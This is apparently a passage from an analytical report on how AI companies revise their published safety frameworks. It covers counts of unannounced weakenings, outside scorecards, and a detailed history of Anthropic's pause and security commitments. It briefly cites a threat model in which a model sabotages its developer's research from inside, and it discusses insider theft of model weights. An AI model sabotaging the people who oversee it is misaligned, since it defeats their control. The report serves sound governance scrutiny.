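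A vaguer rule may also replace one that didn't work. Google DeepMind may have deleted "2x" because AI progress has no agreed unit, so nobody could say when it had doubled. But Meta, which also refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", suggests in a footnote how to recognise it. A model would have to reach the top of the scale on benchmarks in several fields within six months of their publication, and do so for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. The test is imperfect because some benchmarks are too easy, but outsiders could check it. When a developer replaces an unworkable number with something nobody can check, the number's flaws explain why it was removed, but not why its replacement can't be checked. Whether a model then in development would have breached the old rule is further evidence about motive, but readers would have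 to look for it outside the two texts.

Some revisions tighten a commitment in one respect and loosen it in another. Zhu counts these mixed changes as weakenings. This stops a developer from using a minor improvement to cancel out a serious loss, but it also raises the number of weakenings. A reader studying a single revision can record both changes.

Even then, the overall effect may depend on facts outside the text. Meta's Critical threshold now covers more models, but the table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A later paragraph is stricter, requiring safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Whether Meta's rules for Critical models are now tougher depends on which passage its staff follow, and on how many models would materially help an attacker without being essential.

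### Other ways to compare versions

Counting every edit requires no judgement and would have caught Meta's replaced file, but it also picks up many trivial changes. By October 2026, ConductAtlas, a commercial monitoring service, had captured 28 versions of a Meta framework page and reported 27 "important changes" (*Meta Frontier AI Framework*). One entry in its *Document monitoring timeline* records that Meta swapped a news link about a data centre in Canada for one about parental supervision on Threads, Meta's social network. The service correctly described this change as editorial, but someone still has to read all the entries to find the few that matter.

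Scoring each version against an outside rubric can show that a framework is still poor after a revision that improved it, which a list of changes can't. Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A rubric misses any change that its criteria don't cover, though, and a gain on one criterion can hide a loss on another in the total score, so it helps to keep a list of the changes as well.

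Reading only the modal verbs is the quickest method. It would catch Microsoft's "may also inform" but miss the longer review interval, where the verb is "will" in both versions, and Meta's deletion of "match or". Zhu rejected this approach because most of the material changes in the study concerned scope, actor or consequence.

Zhu weights every commitment equally, so an annual discussion counts as much as a condition for releasing a model. Equal weighting is hard to avoid in a study of hundreds of changes, but someone comparing only two versions can rank the changes by importance and spend most of their time on the first few.

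### Checklist

1. Confirm which versions exist from the developer's own pages, and save both files with their source, date and hash.
2. Look for archived copies that have the same label but different text.
3. List every commitment in the old version, one promise to a line.
4. Find each commitment's counterpart in the new version. If there isn't one, search the companion documents.
5. Add any commitments that appear only in the new version.
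6. Check each pair for changes in scope, threshold or trigger, actor, strength, disclosure and consequence.
7. Record the direction of each change, or both directions if it is mixed.
8. Read every account the developer published, and note whether it reports the change and its direction.
9. Keep a separate list of what the wording can't settle, and of the evidence that might settle it.

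## What counts of changes and outside scores show

Comparing two versions by hand shows what one developer did on one occasion. Learning whether developers usually weaken their frameworks, and whether they usually admit it, requires comparing many versions by the same rules, as Zhu did in September 2026. Other groups have scored the frameworks as they stand rather than the changes between versions, and their results sometimes seem to contradict Zhu's.

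Zhu collected 43 framework files, including those that a developer had replaced without changing the label, and traced twelve of the nineteen labelled revisions. Five of the other seven came with redlines, which by definition show every edit. The remaining two, Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0, came with ordinary accounts of the changes but are missing from the results.

The tracing produced 710 rows, one for each commitment. Of these, 536 are promises from an older version that Zhu followed into the next one, and the rest appear only in the newer version. Of the older promises, 306 (57%) changed materially in the revision.

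### How much goes unreported

Zhu's main measure is the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the developer's own account doesn't identify. It has a strict and a lenient form:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{\text{unmentioned} + \text{partly announced}}{\text{all material changes}} \qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{\text{unmentioned}}{\text{all material changes}}$$

Partly announced changes, as before, are those that the account points to without giving their direction.

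Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account, and those eight contain 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and didn't mention 118. The strict rate is therefore (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 / 392, or 30%. Someone who read only the accounts would learn which part of the framework had changed in 70% of cases, but would learn what had changed, and in which direction, in only 36%.

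The other four revisions are xAI's, and they have no rate because xAI published no account of them to check. If all 88 of xAI's material changes are counted as silent, which is how a reader would experience them, the strict rate rises to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
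| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
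| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI 10 to 20 Feb 2025 | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI Feb to Aug 2025 | None | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI Aug to Dec 2025 | None | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | None | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

These rates depend partly on how finely one divides the text, so Zhu also calculated them by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had fully announced any change in it. Even by this generous test, 49% of the 170 affected sections were unannounced under the strict count and 20% under the lenient one.

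Developers seem to report changes to some subjects more often than others. By the strict count, 78% of changes to governance and 72% of changes to testing methods were silent, compared with 53% of changes to what happens after a bad test result. This is mildly reassuring, since readers probably most need to know about that last kind. But each subject has only a few dozen changes, and Zhu draws no conclusions from the differences.

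### Which way the changes went

Of the 306 older promises that changed, Zhu classed 230 (75%) as weakenings, a category that includes removal and relocation to another document. (The table's rows add up to 307 because Zhu's figures for Google DeepMind's version 3.0 differ by one between tables.) Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. The overall share stays between 67% and 78% if any one developer is left out. It falls only to 70% without the changes that weakened a promise in some ways and strengthened it in others, which Zhu counts as weakenings by rule.

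This suggests retreat more than learning, but learning could also explain it. If developers had only been correcting early guesses, and those guesses were as likely to be too lenient as too strict, about half of the corrections should have made a promise tougher. But first drafts may have promised too much overall, as Karnofsky says Anthropic's did on security. A developer that discovers a danger it had overlooked may also add a new promise and leave the old ones unchanged, and the 75% figure excludes new promises.

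When the 173 additions are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes, strengthenings 16% and additions 36%. This looks fairly balanced, but it depends heavily on two companies. Excluding Meta, whose 2026 revision supplied 57 of the additions, raises the share of weakenings to 55%, while excluding Anthropic lowers it to 40%. Naver's additions are probably overcounted because only a summary page of its 2024 framework is still public, and some promises counted as new may have been in the full version.

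The 75% and 48% figures don't measure how important the changes are. Meta's switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is one change among 81, and some of the other 80 involve promises few people would miss. An added commitment counts once, whether it is a major new safeguard or a sentence saying that the company "may" consult experts.

The figures also depend on how much each company had promised to begin with, since a company that had made few or only vague commitments had little to weaken. The two Anthropic versions that Zhu traced forward contained 73 and 69 commitments, compared with 17 in Naver's. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings.

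The 75% figure supports only the claim that developers usually weaken a promise when they rewrite it. To judge whether the framework as a whole became weaker, someone has to read the changes and decide which ones matter.

### Whether developers hide weakenings

By the strict count, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%) and 62% of additions. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, a gap at least this large between them would appear by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.022).

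That p-value overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every change as independent. One person or team may have written the whole changelog for a revision, in which case all its changes would share that team's habits. Zhu raises this objection to a similar test elsewhere in the study. A safer check is to compare changes within each revision. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first, which would happen about 4% of the time if each revision were a coin toss. Several of these comparisons rest on very few cases, however, since OpenAI strengthened only two promises and Microsoft, Naver and Anthropic's version 3.0 only four each.

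Much of the gap also comes from one revision. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. Without that revision, 69% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were made silently, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 9.

The gap nearly disappears on the lenient count. Developers failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.74). But they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention, giving the direction of the change for 45% of them, compared with 68% of the strengthenings they mentioned.

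This fits the wording of changelogs, in which Microsoft "adjusts" an interval and Google DeepMind "sharpens" a definition. Developers point to their weakenings about as often as to their improvements, so it is too strong to say that they hide them, but they are less likely to describe them as what they are. A vague changelog entry is therefore a good place to start comparing the old and new texts, because the change behind it probably weakened the promise.

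### Whether a better changelog helps

Zhu expected itemised changelogs to report more changes than narrative posts. By the strict count, 61% of changes went unreported in revisions with itemised changelogs, compared with 70% in those with narrative posts. Three of the eight revisions had narrative posts, and labelling three at random would produce a gap at least as large about one time in eight, so the difference may well be due to chance.

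Longer accounts don't seem to be much more complete either. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 is 358 words long and has the lowest strict rate of unmentioned changes among the eight accounts. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is about forty times longer and leaves 67% of the changes unmentioned.

Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean that the order was exactly reversed). This explanation is plausible but thinly supported, and the content of the items probably matters more than their number. With eight data points, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six items, for 21 and 27 changes, but their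 strict rates of 86% and 48% were at opposite ends of the table. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, the correlation fell to −0.13.

Redlines are the only form of disclosure that clearly works, though they score zero on silence partly because of how Zhu defines it. To test whether a redline marks every change, Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which isn't among the twelve. Of 61 commitments, 56 kept their substance, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marked all five changes. Anthropic had also published a changelog and an entry in its version history, but readers of those alone would have missed two of the five changes by the strict count and one by the lenient count. Even the redline doesn't show whether those two changes weakened the policy.

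### How far to trust the coding

Zhu is the only person who has coded the data. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 rows. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually, including every material change the model had marked as low-confidence, and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 found one error.

All of the independent checks used language models. Zhu ran the first pass three more times without showing the model any earlier answers, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing. Agreement between the runs was 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change was material, 0.90 to 0.91 on what had happened to the commitment, and only 0.76 to 0.80 on whether the developer had announced, partly announced or not mentioned the change.

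They also disagreed with Zhu because they used "partly announced" far more often. Zhu reread all 249 disputed rows, had fresh copies of the model recode them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements. After this, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

As a last check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but their agreement scores on how far the developer had announced it were 0.59 and 0.60, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. On this sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' coding, compared with 58% under Zhu's, and the share of weakenings was 78% and 77%, compared with 85%.

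The finding that most rewritten promises became weaker is therefore fairly robust, as is the finding that accounts fully describe fewer than half of the changes. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain because it depends on the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced", where the coders agreed least.

Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement among people would be. The models all belong to the Claude family, so they may make the same mistakes, and they all followed the same codebook, written by someone with a hypothesis to test. Anthropic makes Claude, and its revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes counted in the silent revision rate. Nothing in the results suggests that the models favoured Anthropic, but a second human coder would be the obvious remedy. Zhu has released the coding sheet and the source texts, so someone could do this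 without starting from scratch.

Nobody knows whether 64% is unusual. Zhu didn't compare AI with another industry, and the closest precedent, a study of more than a million privacy policies, didn't check each change against the company's own description of it. Banks may describe changes to their terms no better. If so, the figure would reflect how organisations in general write changelogs more than anything specific to AI companies. The practical advice would stay the same, because a reader who relies on the changelog would still miss most of the detail.

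### What scorecards add

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, applied their 65 criteria to twelve frameworks. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm promises more credit than discretionary ones. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

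The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Scores were low partly because the standard borrows from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. But a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing promise on every criterion.

How much companies could improve by copying the best existing promises differs by subject. In governance, a company that did so would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Most companies haven't adopted good existing models such as G42's formal risk committee. In risk analysis, even the best promises would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. A vague threshold may be the best anyone can do for now, but a company has less excuse for not saying who can stop a release.

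The scores have weaknesses. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, and for making a promise whether or not it will keep it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders. Such a company may find a strict promise easy to make, since its models are further from triggering it. G42 came third overall with 24%, and the study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

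The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from benchmark results to whistleblowing policies. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

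Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI, for example, dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because its new score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Reviewers could weigh the indicators in a domain however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

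For safety frameworks alone, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The order matches SaferAI's, except that SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. The institute did its own grading, but it used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on its evidence, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than a fully independent assessment would provide.

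The index's best-known finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. This is the judgment of informed reviewers and agrees with the direction of Zhu's results, but the reviewers didn't compare the texts line by line. The executive summary also overstates the finding slightly, attributing to "reviewers" the view that these retreats have undermined safety frameworks across the board. In the detailed results, that remark comes from one reviewer, who was talking about Anthropic.

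In the press, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) went further, reporting that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" is wrong for several of the most important cases. Anthropic explained at length in 2026 why it was giving up its unilateral pause, and OpenAI's competitor-linked clause and Meta's new rule for High-risk models appear in their changelogs. The word suits some earlier and smaller changes better. For example, Zhu found no mention in Anthropic's 2024 changelog that version 2.0 had already softened the company's promise to pause.

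### When the score and the trend disagree

The next table shows both scores for each developer alongside the share of its changed promises that it weakened. The percentage scores are SaferAI's, and the grades are the Future of Life Institute's for frameworks only. The last column uses the same traced revisions as the earlier table and excludes additions.

| Developer | Framework score | Framework grade, July 2026 | Changed promises that became weaker |
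|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 103 of 117 (88%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 23 of 39 (59%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| xAI | 16% | D | 43 of 66 (65%) |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | 11 of 15 (73%) |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks, but they also weakened the largest share of the promises they changed. Their early versions were detailed, so they had more to cut, and what remained was still more than most rivals had ever offered. The first two columns are useful for choosing which company's framework to trust today, while the last is more useful for judging whether a company's published promises hold up over time.

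SaferAI's 34% score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it doesn't reflect version 3.0, in which Anthropic weakened 56 promises. The Future of Life Institute did take version 3.0 into account and still gave Anthropic the highest framework grade. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after the revision, so the overall grades alone don't show that the policy changed.

Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ and it climbed from sixth place to fourth, partly because its new framework describes risks in more detail. In the same report, reviewers criticised Meta for backsliding on its promises to pause. Both judgements can be right, since the revision added 57 commitments but dropped "Do not release".

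A low score for a current framework also doesn't show whether the company never made a commitment or made one and later removed it. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for risks outside the familiar categories, and none scored above 10%. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's beta framework included a team effort to identify new kinds of risk, but OpenAI later removed that commitment.

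A framework can also improve by the count of changes while outside reviewers still find gaps in it. Google DeepMind strengthened more promises than it weakened in version 3.1, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body at the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

Scoring each version with the same rubric would combine the two approaches. Stelling and colleagues partly did this when xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions during the study. xAI's August 2025 version lost points for making outside testing optional, among other things, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lost points for vaguer thresholds and for no longer naming its review bodies. But the comparison lists only changes that lowered a score, which makes both revisions look more one-sided than they were. Zhu found that xAI also strengthened ten promises in that revision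 and Google DeepMind strengthened seven.

### Watching continuously

Scorecards and studies go out of date quickly. The July 2026 index uses evidence only up to 3 June, and by the end of that month xAI had published a new framework with 44 material changes. The index's D for xAI's framework therefore applies to a version that xAI had replaced before the index came out.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, uses a running log called Watchtower to try to keep up with changes. According to Zhu, the log records edits to the companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Gallagher, writing for the project, says it also tracks apparent violations, which a count of changes or a score for the text would miss.

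One Watchtower case concerns Google's promise to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, but also that Google had done further safety testing and was satisfied with the results. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is an inference, and Google may have done all the testing it promised. Still, the episode raises a fair question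 about the framework that comparing its versions would not have raised.

Watchtower is more useful for finding cases than for showing how common they are. It lists the updates that looked wrong to the people running it but not those that went smoothly, so its entries can't be used to calculate a rate. Zhu points out that it has no defined measure, no check that two people would log the same edit the same way, and no test of whether weakenings go unannounced more often. The violations it reports are a critic's allegations, and the companies dispute some of them.

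## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The best-known commitment in Anthropic's safety framework is to stop if the company's safeguards fall behind its models. Anthropic narrowed this commitment in 2024, made it easier to satisfy in 2025, and in 2026 made most of what remained depend on competitors' actions.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic's commitment in version 1.0 covered both training and release. As Zhu quotes it, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

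Version 2.0 replaced that sentence with a procedure in October 2024. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler interim measures if these gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. Such measures might include blocking some of a model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely. The whole procedure appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and the changelogs record no change to it after version 2.0.

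Zhu treats this as a leading example of a weakening that the developer didn't report. In its announcement, reposted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic described itself as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The example is a good one, but it makes the change look bigger than it was, because the same procedure still contained a pause. Anthropic promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that required the ASL-3 Security Standard, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Interim measures didn't satisfy this rule. Anthropic did give up the promise to stop training when other safeguards were missing. A footnote let training continue once security was good enough, even if protections against misuse weren't ready.

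The rule also applied only to ASL-3. For more dangerous models, Anthropic promised to describe the required safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them, but it never published an ASL-4 standard. In version 2.1 it also dropped an older promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". So once Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the detailed training pause no longer applied, and nothing equally detailed replaced it. The general pledge in the policy's opening summary was the main commitment left for higher levels.

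TIME headlined its February 2026 story on version 3.0 *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. That was accurate about the general pledge, but Anthropic had already removed the specific promise to pause whenever any safety procedure fell behind. It did so in 2024, with little public notice.

Anthropic did explain much of version 2.0 at the time, and some of its reasons came from its own mistakes. In its log of policy updates, it listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that version 1.0 required between a tested model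 and a dangerous one.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. It changed or clarified the rule in three of the four cases, and began tracking the gaps in the fourth, the missing test techniques. A company concerned mainly with looking good would probably not have published the list, but Anthropic's usual remedy was to bring the rule closer to what staff had done.

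### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 changed only the security standard, and Anthropic called it a minor revision. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of model weights by groups such as criminal hackers, corporate spies and "internal employees". A footnote excludes some employees. Before May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

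The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the footnote defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against employees with neither kind of access, but the standard stopped covering the employees who could most easily take the weights.

Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on such people. Its main worry about biological weapons was that large numbers of users would get a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak was a likelier route to that than theft. For automated AI research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside. The argument about AI research is stronger than the one about biological weapons. One employee who leaked the weights could also give many people a model without safeguards,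 so the harm could be large even if few people were able to steal them.

Anthropic had promised to stop training until it met this standard, so easing the standard made a pause less likely and would have made any pause shorter. Someone who compared only the sentences about pausing would have found no change. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections the same month as the revision.

### What version 3.0 gave up, and why

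In February 2026 Anthropic split its policy into plans it would carry out regardless of what its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry. It moved its earlier aim of keeping risk acceptable at every level of capability into the recommendations. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of these recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

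Anthropic now promises to delay only in the two competitor-linked cases described earlier, when it is clearly ahead and when every relevant rival has contained the risk. The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a careless rival could end it by catching up. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also dropped its promises to delete weights and to withdraw a model with inadequate safeguards.

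Zhu counts the removal of the pause commitment as announced, because Anthropic explained in its post that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". That seems fair, but the post doesn't contain the word "pause", and a reader new to the subject could finish it without realising which promise Anthropic had dropped.

Anthropic gave three reasons in the announcement. Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone outside the company that a threshold had been crossed. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels. On the last point, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged its own top security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

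The RAND example uses SL5, a stricter security standard than it needed to. In version 3.0, Anthropic's own recommendation for automated AI research is security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level lower. SL5 was still relevant, because the old policy warned that its highest research threshold might require more than ASL-4 security. But the example shows that Anthropic could not keep the strictest version of its old promise, and leaves open whether it could have kept a more modest one.

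Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because weak definitions would have let it claim to have kept its promise and made the retreat much harder for critics to spot.

### What version 3.0 added

The most substantial addition is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all publicly deployed models and some that only staff use. For each threat, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and describe how its practices have changed since the previous report. It must also say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models. Under the old policy, Anthropic published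 summaries of individual models when it released them, but it did not have to add up the risks in a regular report.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals that it will "openly grade" itself on, rather than hard commitments, and says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it can't reach it. By 2 April 2026, it had reported meeting two goals, which were to launch "moonshot" security research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are real steps, but a company can meet goals like these even if its models become no safer. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching moonshot projects with more detailed ones.

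The third addition is outside review, which Anthropic requires less often than readers of the announcement might expect. A review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish its disagreements. When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic said none of its models yet required a review, though it was running pilots.

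GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the reports and the roadmap but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow. It worried most that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable.

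METR's policy director, Chris Painter, warned in TIME's story that without fixed thresholds that force a decision, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This could happen with risk reports if each one finds slightly more risk than the last and concludes that the benefits still justify it. Over ten reports, Anthropic could accept a level of risk it would have refused all at once. The requirement to describe absolute risk helps, since a reader can compare the newest report with the first, but nothing requires Anthropic to stop when the total gets too high.

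### What the announcement left out

Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision, 27 of which the announcement did not mention even by theme. One of these 27 removed a list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" and might require stronger safeguards. The only entry on the list in version 2.2 was cyber operations, on which Anthropic had promised to consult experts, run specialised tests and record the important results.

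Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 has a cyber threshold to replace that entry. This looks like a serious gap after August 2026, when OpenAI held up work on Astra because of its hacking ability. Anthropic may well test for the same dangers under other policies, but readers of the Responsible Scaling Policy can no longer tell what level of hacking ability would require Anthropic to act.

Version 3.0 also drops two promises that Anthropic made in version 2.2, and the announcement mentions neither. The first was to prepare for emergencies and run exercises, and Anthropic's first example of an emergency was "pausing training in response to reaching Capability Thresholds". The second was to notify the US government if a model needed more than the basic ASL-2 protections. The exercises had some value even if Anthropic never expected to pause, because a company that has practised stopping a training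 run can probably do it faster.

Some commitments moved or changed form. A looser version of Anthropic's plans for security audits now appears in its separate compliance document. The old policy required a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods, had grown fourfold. Under the new policy, risk reports follow a calendar instead. Zhu counts this change as partly announced because the post gives the new schedule but not the removal of the old trigger. A calendar is simpler, but models change more between reports when progress speeds up.

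### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current in mid-November. The table lists the main changes and their likely direction.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April) | Defines the automated research threshold by comparison with progress expected without AI's help, and adds a second way to meet it | Mixed |
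| 3.1 | Adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover | Stronger, but only slightly |
| 3.1 | Drops the requirement that "separate" internal reviewers comment on risk reports | Weaker |
| 3.1 | Covers an internal model if its risks exceed those of models in an earlier report, instead of those of public models | Weaker |
| 3.2 (April) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and requires regular briefings for it | Stronger |
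| 3.3 (May) | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.3 | Requires no separate analysis of a new model that isn't significantly more capable than one already analysed elsewhere, such as in a system card | Slightly weaker |
| 3.4 (July) | Requires progress to be double the fastest past rate as well | Weaker |
| 3.4 | Gives fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Weaker |
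| 3.4 | Lets a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Slightly weaker |
| 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report | Stronger |
| 3.4 | Lets different outside reviewers read different parts of a report | Unclear |

The threshold for new weapons shows why a change can be hard to classify. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" a team build weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 widened it to include weapons comparable to COVID-19. But it also narrowed the threshold by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing the agent to spreading it, which is more than significant help. Anthropic said only that the edit tracks the threat better.

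The automated research threshold matters most, because several other commitments depend on it. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which makes outside review mandatory for heavily redacted reports and triggers the two promises to delay. Anthropic has defined the threshold in three ways since February.

Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) offers two tests. The first is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of that help. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, according to a footnote, because twice the research effort doesn't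 necessarily produce twice the progress.

Anthropic's two accounts of this edit don't quite agree. It wrote on its website that neither main update significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the document's changelog it acknowledged that the new threshold "involves some substantive changes". Someone who read only the website would probably not have opened the redline.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the second test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to research, measured over at least three generations of models.

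Suppose, for example, that models improved ninefold a year at their fastest before AI helped much. Because growth compounds, doubling that rate means improving 81-fold in a year. Suppose also that progress would since have slowed to fivefold a year without AI, but is 30-fold a year with AI's help. Doubling the fivefold rate means improving 25-fold in a year, so the model crosses the version 3.1 threshold. It doesn't cross the version 3.4 threshold, which in this case is 81-fold.

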